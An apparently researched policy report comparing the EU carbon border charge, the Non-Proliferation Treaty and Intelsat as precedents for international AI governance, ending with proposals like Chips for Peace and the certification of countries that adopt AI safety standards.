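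In *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally*, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) models how far other countries' response could go. The countries most likely to respond include Canada, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. With such responses, the world is projected to avoid 73% more CO2 emissions than if the EU applied its policy alone, according to the summary in Crisis Response. That would still be far from a worldwide club.

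A country can also adopt a carbon price but set it very low. Carbon prices worldwide raised $107 billion in 2025 and cover nearly 30% of greenhouse gas emissions, so they raise an average of roughly $6 or $7 per tonne covered. The price of emitting an extra tonne is often higher, because many systems give away most of their permits. Even so, most governments have committed to much less than the $36 per ton that the weakest club in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's table requires.

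### Complaints, exemptions and trade law

Other governments have objected to the charge. Russia opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, and that July the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, condemned carbon border charges as discriminatory. The United States obtained a promise of "additional flexibilities" in a trade statement with the EU in August 2025. In the trade deal it concluded with the EU in January 2026, India secured a commitment that it would receive any flexibility the EU granted to another country. An exemption for one large partner could therefore spread to others, and each exemption weakens the incentive to adopt a carbon price.

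This complaining and bargaining is much milder than retaliatory tariffs, but an earlier European measure met stronger resistance. In 2012 the EU began to require emission permits for all flights to and from its airports. China held up orders for Airbus planes, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. That November the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights. The new charge has lasted longer, perhaps because it began with two years of reporting and allows foreign governments to keep the revenue.

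Nordhaus's tariff would face a more basic legal problem. WTO members must generally charge all other members the same tariffs, and a tariff based on a country's climate policy clearly breaks that rule. Nordhaus accepts this and proposes changing the law rather than stretching an existing exception, which would raise doubts about the club's legitimacy. However, an amendment to the equal-treatment rule takes effect only when every WTO member has accepted it, including the countries facing the tariff.

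Tarr (2026), in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, tries to avoid this with a club that works within existing rules. Members would commit to net-zero emissions by 2050, and the trade measures would apply to carbon-intensive products. Barrett and Dannenberg read past WTO rulings as more favourable to joint action by many countries than to measures by a single government. A narrower penalty is easier to defend legally partly because it threatens less trade, but by Nordhaus's reasoning it will also attract fewer members.

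### Who bears the cost

Nordhaus would exempt countries below some level of income per person until they become middle-income. This protects the poorest countries, but not coal-reliant countries above the threshold, such as South Africa. South Africa and a group of Eurasian countries are the only regions in the model that lose under several versions of the club, because they either make expensive emissions cuts or pay the tariff.

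*A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* (Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri, 2026) adds that a carbon tax in one country can raise prices for consumers elsewhere, so some of the burden falls on people whose governments did not impose the tax. It also finds that the countries that benefit most from trade agreements produce more trade-related emissions. Market access therefore gives strong leverage over the countries whose emissions matter most, but the result may still be unfair to poorer exporters.

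*EU Expands CBAM* reports that the Commission's own review expects the EU's charge to have minimal effects on the world's poorest countries. This may be true on average but wrong for a country that depends on one metal. Bruegel argues that lower-income partners need support because setting up a carbon price requires emissions data and officials to check it.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with this through its Multilateral Fund. Nordhaus leaves such payments out of the model because members could fight over how to divide them. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split. Two of them can propose 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority could overturn that division or any other. The Multilateral Fund has avoided this problem so far, partly because neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other side. Revenue from a carbon border charge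 could finance a similar fund, but the European Commission has proposed that 75% of the revenue from the EU's charge go to the EU budget.

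## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), negotiated in the 1960s, offered states help with nuclear energy in return for giving up nuclear weapons. This offer was a reward for joining, whereas climate clubs depend on making outsiders worse off. The NPT is the best-known attempt to trade a powerful technology for restraint, and the AI proposal Chips for Peace borrows from it.

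US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear material before the treaty existed, in his speech to the UN General Assembly, *Atoms for Peace* (1953). He expected the knowledge behind atomic weapons to eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the governments with nuclear material, including the Soviet Union, give some of it to an international agency, which would allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. This would reduce the stockpiles available for bombs, and it could begin before countries agreed on worldwide inspections. He did not ask the recipients to renounce nuclear weapons in return.

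Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. It never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had proposed, and most countries got their reactors and training directly from the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada or another supplier.

### The terms of the exchange

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons as long as they don't help others get them. The five states that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

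In return, Article IV entitles all members to use nuclear energy peacefully and to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Under the same article, members that can help others should do so, especially in developing areas. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Disarmament was a poor reward for joining the treaty, because it would make outsiders safer too. A state also becomes safer when its neighbours give up weapons, whether or not it joins, so this is a reason to join only if its signing helps persuade them. Nuclear technology was the only part of the bargain that could have been limited to members, but the treaty did not limit it to them.

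Under Article III, members may sell nuclear material and equipment to any state without recognised nuclear weapons if the IAEA inspects the material involved. For years, suppliers took this to cover only the material they sold and any material the buyer produced using their exports. An outsider could import a reactor and keep its other nuclear facilities closed to inspectors, while a member had to open all of its own. This was nearly the reverse of the Montreal Protocol, under which outsiders lost trade unless they made the same cuts as members.

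### What the IAEA gives, and to whom

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the main international channel for the help promised in Article IV. It pays for training, equipment and expert visits, mostly for uses other than nuclear power. Governments propose the projects, which typically breed hardier crops, trace groundwater, control insects by releasing sterilised males or help hospitals treat cancer with radiation. Others support uranium exploration, reactor safety and planning for nuclear power.

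About 150 countries and territories take part in the programme. Its main fund relies on voluntary contributions, with a target of roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s. That averages around €600,000 a year per recipient, which can help a cancer clinic a great deal but is unlikely to change a government's decision about nuclear weapons.

In *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech he gave as a US assistant secretary of state, Ford (2018) presented this help as a benefit that developing countries get from the non-proliferation regime. But a state can benefit without signing the treaty, because eligibility depends on IAEA membership. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, yet all three are IAEA members and can apply. The regime may still make donors more willing to pay.

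### Whether suppliers rewarded restraint

Direct deals between governments involved much more money and technology, and in these deals suppliers often did the opposite of what the bargain implied. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (Matthew Fuhrmann, 2008) found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear cooperation, and that states that had legally renounced them were less likely to.

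Fuhrmann argues that suppliers used nuclear aid to serve their own foreign policy. He later tested this on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed from 1950 to 2000 and found that governments tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies tended to help other democracies. For example, the United States cooperated with Iran until the 1979 revolution, and the Soviet Union cooperated with Libya.

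This pattern may partly reflect who joined the treaty. Many members were small, poor countries with no use for a power reactor, so they would have signed few agreements in any case. Suppliers also became stricter during the period. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), the United States decided in 1978 to export only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporting countries in the 1970s, adopted the same rule in 1992. Until then, most outsiders could buy without accepting the inspections required of members. The large majority of states had already joined the treaty by 1992, so the group's rule can't explain why they did.

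Historians doubt that the bargain was the main reason for the treaty. Contributors to H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), an online forum on international history, describe the United States and the Soviet Union as colluding to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in order to protect their own position. On this account, the promises of technology and disarmament made the treaty easier for other states to accept.

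### Whether nuclear aid led to weapons programmes

The treaty's reward for giving up weapons may help recipients build them, which would defeat its purpose. Fuhrmann (2009) concludes in *Spreading Temptation* that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The 2008 dissertation had reached the same result using Cox regression, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which countries start a programme.

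Fuhrmann argues that nuclear aid creates trained scientists, usable equipment and a nuclear bureaucracy with an interest in expanding. A government that later feels threatened can then build a bomb more cheaply. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, has this effect.

Fuhrmann's other finding complicates this one. If countries already seeking weapons attract more aid, their interest in weapons may explain the aid. Looking only at weapons programmes that start after the aid arrives does not fully solve the problem, because a government may collect civilian technology for years before it does anything researchers count as pursuing a bomb.

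Critics have also questioned which kinds of aid matter. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's book, *Exporting the Bomb*, links the spread of weapons to a much narrower group of transfers, namely bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the two ways to make the explosive material for a bomb. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often have held back developing countries' ability to build weapons.

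Miller tested power programmes separately, with data on each country in each year from 1954 to 2000:

| Country's nuclear power programme | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

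The 0.51% is less alarming than it looks because it represents only about four weapons programmes, and industrialised countries are more likely both to build reactors and to be able to build bombs. After Miller controlled for income and industry, a power programme raised the odds by about 40%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Having an industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that sought weapons, four of nine with a power programme obtained them, compared with three of eight without one.

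Miller's test covers so few cases that it could easily miss a moderate effect. It also leaves out the research reactors and training that Fuhrmann blames. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. The two results are therefore compatible, because nuclear help in general may make weapons programmes more likely even if power stations don't.

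Miller thinks nuclear power programmes have political effects that offset the technical help. The programmes give foreign intelligence agencies sites and purchases to watch, and they leave a country dependent on imports. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government that cheats risks losing its fuel and some of its electricity. Suppliers have more leverage from fuel than from past training or a finished laboratory, because they can still withhold the fuel.

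The IAEA's technical cooperation programme gives a more direct test of Article IV. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) is a statistical study of IAEA aid and weapons programmes. It found that the aid increases the probability of proliferation, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's (2014) introduction to the same journal issue. In a review of the field, Miller ties this result to projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel.

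Since governments choose which projects to request, one that is considering a bomb has more reason to ask for help with uranium than with fruit flies. Brown and Kaplow's result may partly reflect this choice. But even if fuel-cycle requests only reveal an existing interest in weapons, a donor that approves them is still helping countries with that interest.

All of these estimates are fragile. Researchers have proposed more than thirty statistically significant predictors of proliferation, but there have been a few dozen weapons programmes at most. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested these predictors and found that most explain little of the historical pattern, and that even fewer help to predict it. A weak predictor can still be a real cause, but the exact size of these effects is unreliable.

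### Protection and pressure from allies

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons had an ally's promise of protection. Miller counts 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes but did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. They include Japan and both Germanys, which were in dangerous regions but had American or Soviet protection. Gartzke and Kroenig report that a study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber supports the idea that such promises reduce a state's incentive to build its own weapons.

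Security guarantees probably mattered more than civilian technology to the states most able to build a bomb, because those states risked their security by signing. Guarantees don't explain every case, though. France built a bomb while it was in NATO, and Sweden, which was neutral, seriously explored building one but gave up the idea.

Allies also used threats, often alongside nuclear trade. In the 1970s South Korea ran a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Canada would sell South Korea a power reactor only if it ratified the NPT, which it did in April 1975. American officials then warned that if South Korea bought the French plant, it could lose the financing for another reactor and damage its relationship with the United States, which had troops in the country. South Korea cancelled the plant in early 1976. Nuclear trade did bring South Korea into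 the treaty, but the same suppliers were also protecting it from North Korea.

Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, decided for a similar mixture of reasons. It joined the treaty in 1994 after receiving fuel for its power reactors, American money, and promises from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014.

The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because states that don't want weapons are the most willing to sign. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that members were less likely to pursue weapons, even after adjusting for some of these differences between states. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* gives reasons to doubt that existing studies can establish the causes: there are few cases, and the dates on which secret programmes began and ended are uncertain. Even if the treaty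 did restrain its members, the restraint could have come from inspections and pressure from other states rather than from Article IV.

### India, from exclusion to exemption

India refused to sign the treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the United States and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

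Exclusion held back India's nuclear power programme. India had to build most of its own reactors, and by 2008 they were running at about half their capacity because of a uranium shortage. India still did not join the treaty, and it tested more weapons in 1998. Joining would have meant giving up its weapons, because its first test came after the 1967 cut-off for recognised nuclear powers. Changing that date would have required the consent of all five recognised powers and of other members.

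In July 2005 US President George W. Bush and Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume nuclear trade. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told Congress that India was a rising power and a natural partner in Asia, which fits Fuhrmann's account of why suppliers help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its rule for India in September 2008. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to testing, but it kept its weapons.

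| Status | Duty to give up weapons | What inspectors cover | Access to foreign reactors and fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member without recognised weapons | Yes | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Yes |
| Outsider under the early rules | No | Imports and material made with them | Yes |
| Outsider under the 1992 rule | No, but it must open every facility | All nuclear facilities | Only if it accepts these inspections |
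| India since 2008 | No | Facilities it lists as civilian | Yes |

The waiver reduced the advantage of joining the treaty by making it more attractive to stay out. Suppose nuclear trade is worth 10 to a state, and giving up the option of weapons is a loss of 6. If outsiders get no trade, the state gains 4 by joining. If it sees a 50% chance that suppliers will eventually exempt it, staying out is worth 5 on average, so it does better to wait. At a 40% chance, joining and staying out are worth the same.

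Few states could expect India's treatment, because few are as useful to the United States. But after 2008 China went ahead with two more power reactors for Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty and had no waiver. The waiver can be defended on the grounds that more than thirty years of exclusion had failed to bring India into the treaty, and that the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection. No member left the treaty in the following decade, so the waiver probably damaged the credibility of future exclusions more than it damaged existing membership.

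### North Korea and the technology a leaver keeps

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a nuclear power reactor. The promise of help persuaded North Korea to sign but did little to restrain it. It was already secretly building a reactor suited to making plutonium, and did not formally tell the IAEA about that reactor until 1992. The agency then concluded that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

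Construction of the Soviet power reactor never began. The United States made a similar offer in 1994, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. An American-led consortium started building them in 2002 and stopped the following year, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

Article X lets any member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it one day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and argued that it had already served nearly all the notice. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council on 12 February. But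 the treaty's members issued no common statement on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

The Soviet Union had trained North Korean scientists and supplied a research reactor long before 1985, and the reactor North Korea used to make plutonium resembled a British design that was already public. No power reactor obtained through the treaty had been finished when North Korea built that bomb, so none contributed to it. The treaty's weakness was that a member could legally build up its nuclear facilities, as long as it declared them, and then leave with everything it had learned. The standard inspection agreement also ends when a state leaves.

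Suppliers have used their own contracts to try to limit the damage. Since 1978, US law has required new nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right to demand the return of exports if the buyer tests a bomb or ends its inspection agreement. Enforcing that right against a hostile government would be difficult, and the supplier cannot take back what the buyer's engineers have learned.

The other solution is to withhold the most dangerous technology from every state that lacks it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the United States has tried for decades to keep enrichment and reprocessing even from its closest partners. In 2004 President Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling this technology to any state that did not already have it, but they could not agree. Such a ban would limit the technology a state could keep after leaving the treaty, but it would also reduce the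 reward for joining. Many developing countries regard these restrictions as a breach of the promise in Article IV.

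## Intelsat: ownership shares, votes and returns in a satellite network

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members paid for the satellites together, voted on how to run them and divided the income, whereas NPT members mostly got nuclear technology from whichever supplier would sell it to them. Nineteen countries negotiated Intelsat's founding agreement of 1964, and by 1996 it had 139 members, according to Galloway (1996).

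Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that Intelsat could be a model for a jointly owned AI project. Its account of Intelsat agrees in outline with the treaties and with histories written for other purposes, but it gets several details wrong, including some that concern how much power the allies had.

### Why the United States shared the network

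The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States led in communications satellites, and in 1964 no other Western country could put a satellite into orbit by itself. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company owned half by telephone and telegraph companies and half by the public. In June 1964 COMSAT raised $200 million on the stock market, enough to cover the estimated cost of the whole first network. It had ordered a satellite before any international agreement existed.

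The US government had mainly political reasons for sharing, according to Forethought. It wanted a success to counter the Soviet lead in space, and it wanted influence in developing countries, where a jointly owned network would be more welcome than an American one. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system. AT&T planned to use many satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic ran between the United States and Europe. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, because poorer countries could reach them with simpler stations.

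The United States also needed some cooperation from other countries. A call to France required a ground station in France, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave every country one vote.

A 1999 US Senate report gives a more commercial explanation, which is that no single company was willing to take on the risk of a global system in 1963. AT&T's plan suggests that a company would have paid for the busy Atlantic routes. The risk was probably in serving everyone else, which the government cared about most.

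### Why the others accepted unequal terms

European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated with the United States as a bloc. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (Slotten, 2015) traces Canada's support for the American plan to a cabinet meeting in August 1963.

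The Europeans also had reason to accept votes weighted by use. Slotten points out that Western Europe gained more from weighted voting than most of the world did, and that Britain took the International Monetary Fund as its model. If each country had had one vote, developing countries would eventually have outvoted Europe as well as the United States.

The terms were also temporary. The 1964 agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, with the goal of having them in force a year later. Both sides expected European technology to improve by then, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position. The United States accepted less influence later in return for control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. But the interim terms stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, so any delay favoured the Americans. The permanent terms took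 effect in February 1973, three years late.

### What a member paid and received

Each member had a quota, a percentage based on its expected use of the network, which determined its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the terms:

| Item | Terms from 1964 |
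|---|---|
| Capital | Each member paid its quota of an estimated $200 million: $122 million for the United States, $16.8 million for Britain, $100,000 for the Vatican. Payments beyond that were voluntary |
| Charges | Users paid for capacity at a rate that covered running costs, repayment of the capital and a return on it |
| Return | The repayment and the return went to members according to their quotas |
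| Contracts | The best bid won. If bids were equally good, Intelsat spread the work among members roughly by quota |
| Inventions | Members could use the results of work that Intelsat paid for without royalties, but only in Intelsat's own equipment |
| Ground stations | Members could own and run their own, with the governing committee's approval |

Forethought lists free access to "all inventions, technical data and information" among the benefits, but this overstates the access. The agreement excluded launch technology, and a French company that wanted to build satellites for a rival network gained no right to use the inventions.

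The contracts probably disappointed the other members more. By 1972 the United States had supplied 52% of the capital, but Intelsat had spent 92% of its money there. The rule on equal bids did little for the other members, because it helped a foreign company only if its bid was as good as an American one. COMSAT, which managed the network, also preferred to do research itself, but under pressure from other members it raised the share of spending on outside contracts from 13% in 1968 to 50% by 1972.

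*Competition by Private Carriers in International Commercial Satellite Traffic* (Snow, 1984) reports that Intelsat set its charges to pay members 14% a year on their net investment. Members paid much of this return themselves through those charges, so the 14% overstates their gain.

Suppose the network is worth $500 million and a country accounts for 1% of its use. The country's charges include $700,000 a year for the return on capital. If it is not a member, that money goes to the members. If it joins, it has to invest $5 million but gets the $700,000 back each year. A country that borrows the $5 million at 8% would gain $300,000 a year, while one that borrows at 14% would gain nothing. In the early 1980s, when interest rates were above 10% in many countries, the advantage must often have been small.

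This arrangement also reduced arguments over prices. A member whose share of the investment matched its share of use got back as an owner whatever extra it paid as a customer. Investment shares therefore had to be adjusted as use changed. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a paper from the talks on the permanent terms, gives the example of a member with 3% of the investment and 4% of the use. That member would buy another 1% of the investment, and the money would go to members whose shares had shrunk.

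Countries that stayed out could still use the satellites, and under the permanent agreement they paid the same rates as members. In *INTELSAT*, a mid-1980s defence of the organisation, Pelton counts 110 members but 170 countries and territories with service. Non-members also benefited as prices fell. According to Snow, a telephone channel cost $32,000 a year at first and less than $5,000 by 1984.

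Satellite service was therefore open to non-members, although Intelsat could have limited it to members. Membership probably grew anyway because joining cost so little. A country could join with an investment share as small as 0.05%, earn the same rate of return as the United States and take part in decisions.

Leaving Intelsat was less attractive than leaving the NPT. A country that withdrew kept its ground station and trained engineers, but the satellites stayed with the other members. It also had to pay its share of the contracts Intelsat had already signed.

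### Who could block what under the 1964 rules

Forethought puts the initial American share of the votes at 60.1%, but the agreement lists 61.0%. The difference affects whether the United States could lose its majority as more countries joined. Later members could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. At that limit, a 61.0% share would fall to 50.6%, still a majority, while a 60.1% share would fall to 49.9%.

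The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote, but a meeting was valid only if other members holding at least 8.5 percentage points attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges and the terms for new members, needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from others. The other founders together had only 39 points, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States.

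If the members had not decided within 60 days, 8.5 points became enough for the choice of the first global satellites and for some budgets, contracts and launches. Among the founders, the rules worked out as follows:

| Allies voting with the United States | Their points | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
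| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and France | 14.6 | Yes | Yes |

The European members had 30.5 points. If they all voted together, they could block charges or new admissions indefinitely, but they could block the choice of satellite for only 60 days. After that, Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly enough votes to help the United States win, so Europe needed at least one of them on its side. Europe also lost its veto if Britain, France or West Germany sided with the United States and those three countries.

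New members further weakened Europe's veto, because Europe's share shrank while the threshold stayed at 12.5 points. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could reach the threshold with their support and that of its three non-European allies. Forethought infers from the 12.5-point rule that important decisions required some European votes, but the rule guaranteed this only at the start.

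In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, because governments that know they would lose a vote have a reason to settle beforehand.

### The permanent terms of 1973

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) reduced American control. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Governments met in an Assembly of Parties, and the telecommunications organisations that invested on their behalf met separately as the Meeting of Signatories. The treaty gave each member one vote in both bodies, although Forethought describes votes in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted.

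Weighted voting continued on the Board of Governors, which approved budgets and contracts. Its votes depended on use, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them, and any excess went in equal parts to the other governors. A major decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it
- all but three of the governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes

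With 40% of the votes, the United States could block a decision on its own under the first route but not under the second. On a board of 20, for example, any 17 governors could overrule it, so it needed three others to join it in blocking a proposal. To pass a proposal with two thirds of the votes, it needed the support of at least three other governors who together held 26.7% of the votes.

The United States had promised to renegotiate, but it could have held out longer under the interim rules. It probably gave way because other members were getting closer to being able to build their own satellites, and it wanted them to stay in a single network.

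### Rival networks and the control of rockets

The Soviet Union proposed a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with eight allies in 1971. Every member had one vote, but Intersputnik remained tiny compared with Intelsat. The Soviet Union used long-distance communications mostly at home, so it had less reason to invest in an international system. An equal vote was worth little to most other countries because the network reached few of the places they wanted to call.

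Europe was a more serious competitor. Snow explains that industrial countries wanted separate networks partly to offset American dominance of Intelsat and partly to support their own aerospace companies. For years, though, they depended on American rockets. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson restricted American help for foreign communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat. According to Snow, many observers also believed that during the talks on the permanent agreement, the United States threatened to withhold rockets.

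This worked as an exclusion penalty for a while. When France and West Germany asked for help launching their Symphonie satellites in 1968, NASA would agree only if the project remained experimental. But the threat depended on an American launch monopoly, and it gave Europe a reason to build its own rocket, Ariane. Ariane first flew in 1979 and later won most of the world's commercial launches.

The permanent agreement was a compromise on rival networks. Members could set up regional networks, but they had to consult Intelsat first about technical interference and economic harm, and Intelsat could only make recommendations. European and Arab countries then created the Eutelsat and Arabsat networks, and Indonesia's Palapa satellites also served its neighbours.

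The possibility of leaving for another network also improved the terms inside Intelsat. In 1973, at Algeria's request, Intelsat began leasing spare satellite capacity for domestic use at a reduced price. A transponder, the unit on a satellite that relays signals, cost $1 million a year and later $800,000. By 1984, 31 countries had leases. Snow interprets the policy partly as an attempt to discourage countries from building their own satellites.

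### Competition and privatisation

In 1983 American companies began asking their government for permission to compete with Intelsat. Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout* describes the leading applicant, Orion, as a small company with no satellites and no known customers. President Ronald Reagan nevertheless approved competition in 1984. Pelton reports that more than 70 countries sent the US government letters or diplomatic notes of concern. They objected that the United States was changing a shared arrangement without renegotiating it.

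Intelsat charged the same rates on busy and quiet routes, so customers on busy routes were in effect making a side payment to those on quiet ones. This left Intelsat vulnerable, because the arrangement lasted only as long as customers on the busy routes had no cheaper alternative. Suppose 90 channels across the Atlantic cost $50 each to provide, and 10 channels to remote islands cost $150 each. A uniform price of $60 covers the total. If a competitor serves only the Atlantic, it can charge $55 and take those customers, leaving Intelsat with ten channels that it can't provide for $60 each without a loss.

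Undersea cables had competed with Intelsat from the beginning, but the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, in 1988, was a much greater threat. During the 1990s Intelsat lost most of its telephone traffic between places linked by such cables. By then the end of the Cold War had also weakened the American political motive for a shared network. Wear (1995), Intelsat's general counsel, argued in *INTELSAT* that the industry no longer needed government patronage. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

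A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to ensure that the private company kept serving the whole world. Its director general complains in *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) that Intelsat pays far less towards ITSO's budget than their contract requires. The contract bases the funding on ITSO's spending in an initial period but leaves the amount to good-faith negotiation, which the director general considers ITSO's main weakness. The director general hoped for a joint commitment with SES, the Luxembourg company that has since bought Intelsat.

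## Proposals to trade access to AI for safety rules

Intelsat's members jointly owned one network. Three proposals for AI would instead let each country keep its own AI companies and connect members through common safety rules. States that adopt the rules would get access to chips, AI systems or markets, and those that refuse could lose it. No government has adopted any of these plans, so they can only be judged by how well their incentives fit together and how similar arrangements have worked.

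### Chips for Peace

The United States and its democratic allies dominate the supply of AI chips. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that they use this position to found a club whose members make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation:** each member makes companies on its territory meet common standards for frontier AI, aimed only at preventing global catastrophes.
- **Benefit sharing:** the states that gain most from AI pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to poorer members.
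- **Non-proliferation:** members keep high-risk AI systems away from outsiders, with export controls on chips and cloud computing and better protection of AI models against theft.

Benefit sharing compensates members for the other two commitments, since safety rules burden a country's AI companies and export controls reduce its chip companies' sales. Non-proliferation protects the safety rules by keeping outsiders from building the dangerous systems that members have agreed to restrict. It also gives states a reason to join, because few would accept the rules if they could buy the same chips without them.

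O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, and proposes that members agree on standards and write them into their own laws. To enforce the standards, experts from a central organisation would inspect the results, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and AI systems.

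The proposal does not specify who would decide to expel a member. The threat of expulsion is also much stronger against some members than others. A country that imports all its chips would lose a great deal. But expelling the United States would end the club, and the club could hardly expel Taiwan, where TSMC made about 90% of advanced AI chips in 2024, or the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines needed to produce those chips.

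O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. If China built its own supply of advanced chips, the club would be much weaker without China as a member. The plan also works best if private companies do most frontier development, because a government that builds AI for its own security may be reluctant to enforce the rules on itself.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries that had adopted the agreed safety standards and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so countries with leading laboratories would not have to open them to foreign inspectors.

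Certified countries would ban imports of goods made wholly or partly with AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US and China, though rivals, both use the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, to decide who may enter their markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same standards.

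A country can turn away an aeroplane more easily than a product designed with help from an uncertified AI model, because that product may look like any other. The Montreal Protocol's parties faced a similar problem and decided that they could not restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The restrictions on chip exports look more practical than the import ban.

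The plan's most original feature is that countries might have to enforce these restrictions to keep their own certificates. Suppose AI trade with an uncertified country is worth 3 to a member, and AI trade with the certified group is worth 20. The member would prefer to keep both, but if trading with the outsider meant losing its certificate, it would give up 20 to keep 3, so it would enforce the ban. Punishing an outsider normally requires states to coordinate, but under this rule each member would have its own reason to do it unless members agreed not to.

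The rule would fail if the outsider were large enough. If the uncertified country were the United States and trade with it were worth 30, the member would give up its certificate rather than the trade. The group therefore needs some of the largest AI markets from the start. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could begin and admit others later. Being able to start without the others might also help negotiations on a wider agreement, because states that delayed could no longer block everyone.

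The plan covers only civilian AI. A government could avoid the rules by running a dangerous project under its military or intelligence services, and the plan leaves that problem to separate arms control talks.

### Keeping chips while frontier development stops

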